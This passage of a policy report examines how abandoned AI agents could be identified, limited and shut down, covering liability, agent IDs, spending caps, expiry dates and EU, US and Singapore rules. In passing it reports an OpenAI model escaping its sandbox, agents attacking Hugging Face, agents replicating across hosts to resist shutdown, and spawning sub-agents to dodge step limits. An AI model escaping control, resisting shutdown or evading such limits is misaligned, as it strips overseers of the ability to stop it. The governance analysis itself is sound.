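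Zittrain pointed out in 2024 that nobody had an inventory of where people had installed AI agents, who had set them up or what they expected them to do. He compared abandoned agents to space junk, recalling that the US military began tracking the larger pieces in the late 1990s but nobody took responsibility for removing them.

| Party | What it can find out | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Everything in the agent's logs | The whole agent |
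| Developer of a hosted model | Which account calls the model, and what text it sends | Calls to that model |
| Hosting company | Who rents the machine, and how much computing it uses | The machine and everything on it |
| Payment provider | Who paid, whom and when | Later payments, but not use of prepaid credit |
| Affected website | The agent's visits and messages | Access to that site |

The hosting company has almost as much power to stop an agent as the operator does, but much less information about it. It may be unable to tell an abandoned agent from a busy online shop without looking at what its customer is doing.

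*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, is an early source for many of the remedies. It suggests that more than one party should be able to switch off an agent, including the company that runs it as a service and the owner of the data centre or chips. If either could have stopped serious, continuing harm and didn't, it might bear some of the responsibility.

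When more parties can act, it is more likely that at least one will. If three parties each had an independent 50 per cent chance of acting on a given day, the chance that at least one acted would be 87.5 per cent. The real figure would be lower because all three would probably be waiting for the same complaint.

### When the agent runs at home

Many people run OpenClaw on their own computer but pay a company for the model. No hosting company can switch off such an agent, but the model's developer can still close the account. If the collector downloaded an open-weight model and ran that at home too, the developer could no longer stop the agent, and there would be no model bill to stop paying. Websites could still block the agent, and his internet provider could disconnect him, though that would also cut off everyone else in the house.

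Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, point out that no intermediary can monitor agents that people run locally. They suggest collecting reports from the people and other agents that deal with these agents. Such a report can describe what an agent did, but may not help anyone find its operator if the agent is anonymous.

An agent that had spread across several hosting companies would be even harder to stop. If three companies each hosted a copy, and the copies replaced any that disappeared, each company would have to shut down its copy at about the same time. Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose*, a commentary on self-sovereign agents, says that today's most advanced systems may already have the abilities needed to spread across hosting companies.

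### Who answers for the harm?

Shavit and colleagues imagine a user who asks an agent to buy what she needs to bake a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and she notices too late to get a refund. The developer could have trained a more reliable model. The company running the agent could have required approval for purchases, the user could have refused to let it spend money, and the airline could have asked for a person's consent. Each can blame the others, and whoever ends up paying may have had no reasonable way to prevent the mistake.

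One proposal is that at least one person or organisation should be accountable for every direct harm that would otherwise go uncompensated. This requires society to agree on what precautions a careful developer, service company and user would take. After an accident, investigators could then ask who had failed to take them.

There is a fairly strong case for holding the collector responsible. As Tech Policy Press' *The Internet Was Built for Human Agency* argues, people and organisations remain responsible for the goals they set, the permissions they grant and the systems they deploy. The collector also stopped checking on the agent. But if the agent did something bizarre after a change to the model, the developer might share the blame.

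Liability is useful partly because it gives people a reason to prevent harm. Suppose the forgotten agent has a 1 per cent chance each month of causing $10,000 of damage, an average of $100 a month. A monthly check that would prevent half of that damage and take $5 worth of the collector's time is clearly worth doing. But he has no financial reason to do it unless he expects to pay for the damage, and he won't expect that if nobody can trace the agent to him.

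*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) applies principal-agent theory to AI agents. This economic theory studies what goes wrong when one party acts for another who can't fully observe it. Zittrain similarly wants the law to take the word "agent" seriously. Human agents such as financial advisers often have a duty to put their clients' interests before their own, so they shouldn't choose an investment because it pays them a commission. A free AI agent could have the same conflict of interest if its maker earned money by steering users towards certain products.

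A duty of loyalty would do little about the forgotten agent, because it is still following the collector's instructions when it buys cameras. The duty would help more if it required the agent to ask the collector from time to time whether to keep buying them.

Applying existing law to agents also raises unsettled questions. CSET's *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World*, a report from a Georgetown University research centre, lists several:

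- whether an agent can have the "state of mind" that some legal rules require
- whether it could be a legal person
- how courts might use industry standards to judge negligence
- how the existing rules on principals and agents would apply.

Some scholars have proposed making agents legal persons and requiring them to carry insurance. Without insurance, victims could have a claim against an agent that might own nothing to pay them with. Insurance could compensate them even if the operator had disappeared, and an insurer would have a reason to check that someone was still in charge.

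### Giving agents an identity

An operator can be held accountable only if they can be identified. Shavit and colleagues suggest giving each running agent a unique identifier, similar to a business registration, that contains information about its user. Chan and other researchers developed the idea in 2024 in work that included *Visibility into AI Agents*. In their 2025 paper, they distinguish an agent ID, which identifies one running copy of an agent, from identity binding, which links that copy or its actions to a legal person or company.

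For the camera agent, the system could work like this:

1. A trusted intermediary checks the collector's identity and issues an ID that is hard to forge.
2. The agent presents the ID when it contacts someone, and the recipient's software confirms that it is valid without learning the collector's name.
3. If a camera owner complains, the intermediary contacts the collector. It reveals his name only to people entitled to know it, such as investigators.
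4. If he doesn't reply, the intermediary cancels the ID, and services that require one stop dealing with the agent.

Existing technology can only partly identify an agent. A login token usually works for a single service, and an internet address can change or have several users. An agent ID could connect different websites' complaints about the same agent and link sub-agents to the agent that started them.

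Zittrain proposes labelling network traffic that comes from an agent, with a way to reach whoever is behind it. As with a car's licence plate, the public wouldn't automatically learn the owner's name from the label. To encourage people to use labels, he suggests limiting their liability if something goes wrong. An agent without a label would attract suspicion, for example if it ordered a thousand pizzas.

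However, if an agent caused $100,000 of damage and the limit was $20,000, someone else would bear the other $80,000. This may still be better for victims than unlimited liability for an operator nobody can identify.

Tech Policy Press reports that an authorisation system for the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to outside tools, is in development. It is based on OAuth, an existing login standard. Another protocol, Agent2Agent, is meant to let agents from different companies find and work with one another. These protocols can help establish what an agent may do, but an agent may still have permission to act after its operator has stopped paying attention.

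Websites would also have to distinguish agents from ordinary software, which has no such ID. AI Frontiers cites a Cloudflare report that over half of internet traffic is now non-human and that requests from AI agents have risen by more than 1,700 per cent. Chan and colleagues think requiring all software to carry IDs would be infeasible. They suggest separate channels for agents, which could have higher request limits to encourage agents to use them. A website could close its agent channel during an emergency while staying open to people.

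### What could go wrong with IDs and registers

Identifying agents threatens privacy. If records of an agent's activity leaked, attackers could learn which services it used and plant malicious instructions there. Losing anonymity could also expose whistleblowers or people with stalkers. For these reasons, Shavit and colleagues would often let agents remain anonymous and expect identification mainly from those that handle private data or money. The camera agent's first email would probably not need an ID, although a seller could demand one before agreeing to a sale.

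Criminals have good reason to steal or forge IDs. Even a genuine ID shows only who was responsible when the intermediary last checked, so an intermediary that never contacts operators again will keep vouching for abandoned agents.

A register could also record what tools an agent may use, how closely people oversee it and who has tested it. Chan and colleagues warn that these entries may become outdated as an agent continues to operate. They also describe TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without doing the checks it claimed to do. One study found that websites it certified were significantly less trustworthy than those it hadn't. A weak register could be worse than none because it could make bad agents look safe.

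The cost would fall hardest on small users. A $20 yearly fee would raise the cost of the cheapest idle agent in the earlier example by 59 per cent, and that of the most expensive by 1 per cent. Exempting cheap agents would solve this problem but leave out many of the agents that people are most likely to forget.

### Keeping a record

Shavit and colleagues also recommend giving users a ledger of everything their agent has done. A ledger slows the agent less than asking for approval before each action, but the user learns of a mistake only after it happens. So they think actions that people review only in the ledger should be easier to reverse than actions that require approval.

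A ledger would mainly help someone else work out what the agent had promised and to whom, since the collector won't read the ledger of an agent he has forgotten. To be good evidence, it has to be stored where the agent can't alter it, so another company may hold a detailed record of the collector's messages and purchases. Shavit and colleagues warn that people may censor themselves if they expect others to read such records, and that authoritarian governments could use monitoring systems for control.

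### Spending caps

The measures above depend on someone noticing a problem. A cap on total spending can stop an agent even if no one does, but a monthly cap may not. The camera agent costs about $28 a month when idle, so a cap of $30 a month would never stop it while it stays idle. A total cap of $100 would stop it after about 109 days.

Cheaper models weaken this protection, because at 9 cents a day the same $100 would last about three years. The cap also has to apply to money the agent earns, or a profitable agent could keep topping up its own account.

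Spending is a poor measure of the harm an agent does to other people. In the earlier example, an email cost one cent to send and took $1 of the recipient's time to read. An agent with a $100 limit could send 10,000 of these emails and use up $10,000 of other people's time.

### Expiry dates

Shavit and colleagues suggest that agents should periodically "time out" until a person reviews and reauthorises them. This is the most direct remedy for a forgotten agent, because the agent stops unless its operator renews it. If renewal is due every 30 days and the collector loses interest at a random moment, the agent runs for another 15 days on average and 30 at most, instead of almost three years.

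Zittrain would limit agents by steps instead of days. He borrows the idea from "time to live", a rule that prevents lost data from circulating on the internet forever. Each packet of data carries a number, and every router that passes it on subtracts one. When the number reaches zero, the router discards the packet. An agent would stop after a set number of steps until a person restarted it. Others could also read its limit, so an agent allowed a million steps might attract closer attention.

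A step limit suits fast agents. The half-hourly agent in the earlier example would need about six weeks to reach a limit of 10,000 steps, while a busy coding agent might reach it much sooner. An operator could sensibly set an end date as well, to stop slower agents.

Routers can enforce a packet's time to live because each router lowers the count itself. For agents, the companies that supply models and rent out computers could keep the count. If everything runs on the operator's own computers, the operator's software has to keep the count, and the operator can change it. An agent could also get around the limit by starting a sub-agent with a full allowance just before its own ran out, so any sub-agents would have to share what was left of the original allowance.

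Renewals also take work. A company that spent five minutes a month on each of its 1,000 agents would need about 83 hours a month. It would be tempted to renew them all automatically, which would defeat the purpose. People who click through permission prompts would probably click through renewal requests too. The method works best on operators who have lost interest and don't answer at all.

An expiry date can also stop a useful agent. If an agent reminds a patient to take medicine and its operator is in hospital, a missed renewal shouldn't end the reminders without warning. The operator could name a second person to receive the renewal request.

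### Shutdown without loose ends

An agent that stops suddenly can leave other people waiting. Shavit and colleagues give the example of an agent that is switched off after inviting two of the five people needed for a meeting. They suggest that an agent should prepare a fallback before it starts, such as a script that tells the two guests the meeting may not happen. Such a script is harder to prepare for more complicated tasks, and in some cases a second agent might have to clean up after the first.

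The camera agent may have made offers that their recipients haven't yet answered. To shut it down in an orderly way, the user would first stop it from making new offers, then have it withdraw the open ones and tell anyone expecting payment. Next, the user would cancel scheduled jobs and end any sub-agents. The user would remove the agent's passwords last, because it needs email access to withdraw offers. If spending is the only problem, the user may just need to remove the agent's access to money, and the rest of its work can continue.

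This orderly procedure suits an agent that is merely unwanted, but an agent that is breaking into computers has to lose its access immediately, even if that leaves tasks unfinished. Shavit and colleagues also say that an agent must not be able to obstruct its own shutdown, and that shutting down on request should generally take priority over its other goals. They allow for exceptions, such as when an agent is helping in a life-threatening emergency.

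Some actions can be undone. Banks already cancel fraudulent payments, and Chan and colleagues propose similar "rollbacks" for agents' mistakes. But merchants may resist because they can't plan well if customers' agents often cancel orders. A rollback also can't repair a physical injury or return the time people spent reading emails.

Anyone who can have an agent switched off can also abuse that power. A rival collector might report the camera agent just before an auction. For minor complaints, a hosting company could first pause the agent's outgoing messages and give the operator a few days to respond. This protects honest operators, and an abandoned agent would still be switched off when nobody responded.

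### What the EU's AI Act requires

Most agents count as AI systems under the EU's AI Act, but few of its strict duties would apply to the collector. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that most duties cover only "high-risk" systems. These are safety components of certain regulated products, and systems intended for use in eight listed areas, such as education and the administration of justice. Under draft guidelines from May 2026, a general-purpose system would also be high-risk unless its provider clearly excluded high-risk uses in all its documents. A disclaimer in the terms of service wouldn't be enough if other documents suggested the system could be used in those ways.

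The EU has postponed the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Even then, the collector wouldn't count as a "deployer", the Act's term for an operator, because the definition leaves out people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes.

Where the duties do apply, Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use and bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose competent overseers and give them authority to act. The deployer must also monitor the system and suspend it if it threatens health, safety or fundamental rights.

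Gardhouse and colleagues find a gap between these two articles. The provider may leave some oversight measures to the deployer, but the Act doesn't clearly require the deployer to carry them out. A company could therefore run an agent that has a working stop button while nobody regularly checks whether the agent should be stopped.

They also doubt that stopping and reversing an agent will always be technically possible. Someone has to specify in advance what triggers an automatic kill switch, which is difficult for an agent that meets new situations. A rollback needs a known safe state to return to. The objection about triggers is weaker for a manual switch, since a person can react to something nobody predicted.

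The Act sets no maximum running time for an agent and doesn't require anyone to renew the agent's permission. It does require high-risk systems to be open to oversight for as long as they are in use and to perform consistently throughout their life. Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, which may be too short. Anthropic took about six to eight months to discover its January breach, so a company that kept logs only for the minimum period might have deleted the evidence by then.

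Separate rules cover the developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. A voluntary code of practice, which 24 developers have signed, explains how to comply. The code requires signatories to assess the risk of losing control of a model and to test how the model behaves as an agent that uses tools to pursue a goal over time. Gardhouse and colleagues say the code offers little detail on how to reduce that risk and doesn't discuss emergency stops.

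### Reporting incidents to the authorities

Providers of high-risk systems and developers of the most advanced models must report serious incidents under the Act when they can establish a causal link to their system or model. That link is hard to establish when an accident involves a model, a harness, several tools and an operator's settings, and no single company has all the records. Gardhouse and colleagues call this the "many-hands problem". The Act mostly does not cover companies that make only the tools, even though an agent's tools largely determine what it can do.

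Authorities can order a company to withdraw a system from the market. They can also ask online services to restrict access to the interface people use to reach it. These powers are the closest thing authorities have to an off switch, but they wouldn't stop a model that someone had already downloaded.

The authorities also have limited staff. The EU's AI Office had about 125 employees in late 2025, spread over six units with many duties besides overseeing agents. By comparison, METR, which mostly evaluates risks from agents, had 30. With a staff that size, the AI Office is unlikely to pursue one forgotten agent that sends unwanted emails.

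### The United States and Singapore

Gardhouse and colleagues contrast the EU's approach with California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act, which base their main duties on who develops a system rather than on its intended use. This avoids arguments about what an agent is for. But both laws focus on large developers, so they may not cover a dangerous agent from a small company.

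California requires developers of frontier models, the most advanced kind, to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. They have 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of the incidents the law counts as critical involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, so the camera agent's emails wouldn't qualify.

New York's law, which sets a limit of 72 hours, takes effect on 1 January 2027. From then, large developers will also have to file a statement with the state that identifies them but not the agents running on their models. Neither state's law bases its duties on how long an agent has been running.

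NIST, the US standards body, issues voluntary guidance. In February 2026 its AI centre started an initiative on agent standards, covering security and identity, and in March it published a report on the difficulties of monitoring AI systems after release. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, also from early 2026, is voluntary too. It recommends limiting agents' autonomy and their access to tools and data, and deciding in advance which steps need a person's approval.

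### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

All these measures assume that people will build very autonomous agents and then try to control them. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) divides systems into five levels of autonomy and argues that developers should stop short of the highest. The four researchers worked at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked the following year.

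| Level | What the model controls |
|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next |
| Router | Which of several set paths the program follows |
| Tool call | Which tool to use, and with what inputs |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, and whether to continue |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run |

Researchers reviewed product descriptions, industry surveys, news reports and research, and considered how each level of agent autonomy affects 14 values, including privacy, safety and efficiency. Some benefits increase with autonomy, but so do many risks. At the first four levels, developers control what code the agent can use, so they can block contact with outsiders, for example. An agent that writes and runs its own code might create a security breach that nobody foresaw.

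Mitchell and colleagues also cite a nuclear false alarm in 1980, when computers wrongly indicated that over 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and discovered the error. This is a good argument for keeping people in charge of nuclear weapons, but it is less relevant to routine approvals, where people tend to miss dangerous commands.

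Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers think fully autonomous systems could help us understand human intelligence or make up for human error. Others hope that artificial general intelligence, which they expect to be fully autonomous, will help solve problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control over any such system.

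Shavit and colleagues treat an agent's autonomy as a matter of degree, which depends on how difficult its goals and surroundings are, how well it adapts and how little supervision it needs. They say that as autonomy increases, people should add safeguards and keep agents away from some uses altogether, such as controlling weapons, but they don't propose a ban at any level of autonomy. As an example of a benefit, they describe an agent that writes code, runs it, examines the results and makes corrections, so its user doesn't have to direct each step. They don't claim that the benefits outweigh the risks.

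That agent already counts as fully autonomous under the table above, as do the coding agents that many programmers now use every day. This makes it hard to accept Mitchell and colleagues' conclusion that full autonomy has "no clear benefit". But elsewhere in the paper they define full autonomy more narrowly, as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints". Under that definition, a coding agent confined to a secure sandbox wouldn't be fully autonomous, and the two papers' positions are much closer.

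Whether the constraints will hold is still disputed. The OpenAI model that spent an hour getting out of its sandbox didn't meet the narrower definition when it started the task, but did once it got out. This supports Mitchell and colleagues' caution, since a developer may try to build a limited agent and fail. But their review doesn't measure how often that happens, so we can't tell from it whether a ban would prevent more harm than better sandboxes. Cohen and colleagues' proposed ban would cover fewer systems, because it applies only to highly capable long-term planners.

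Neither ban would likely cover the camera agent. Mitchell and colleagues' levels don't depend on how long a system runs, and an agent that only searches websites and sends emails is at most a multi-step agent. It could keep making offers until its credit ran out, whereas a 30-day expiry date enforced by the model's developer would stop it within a month.
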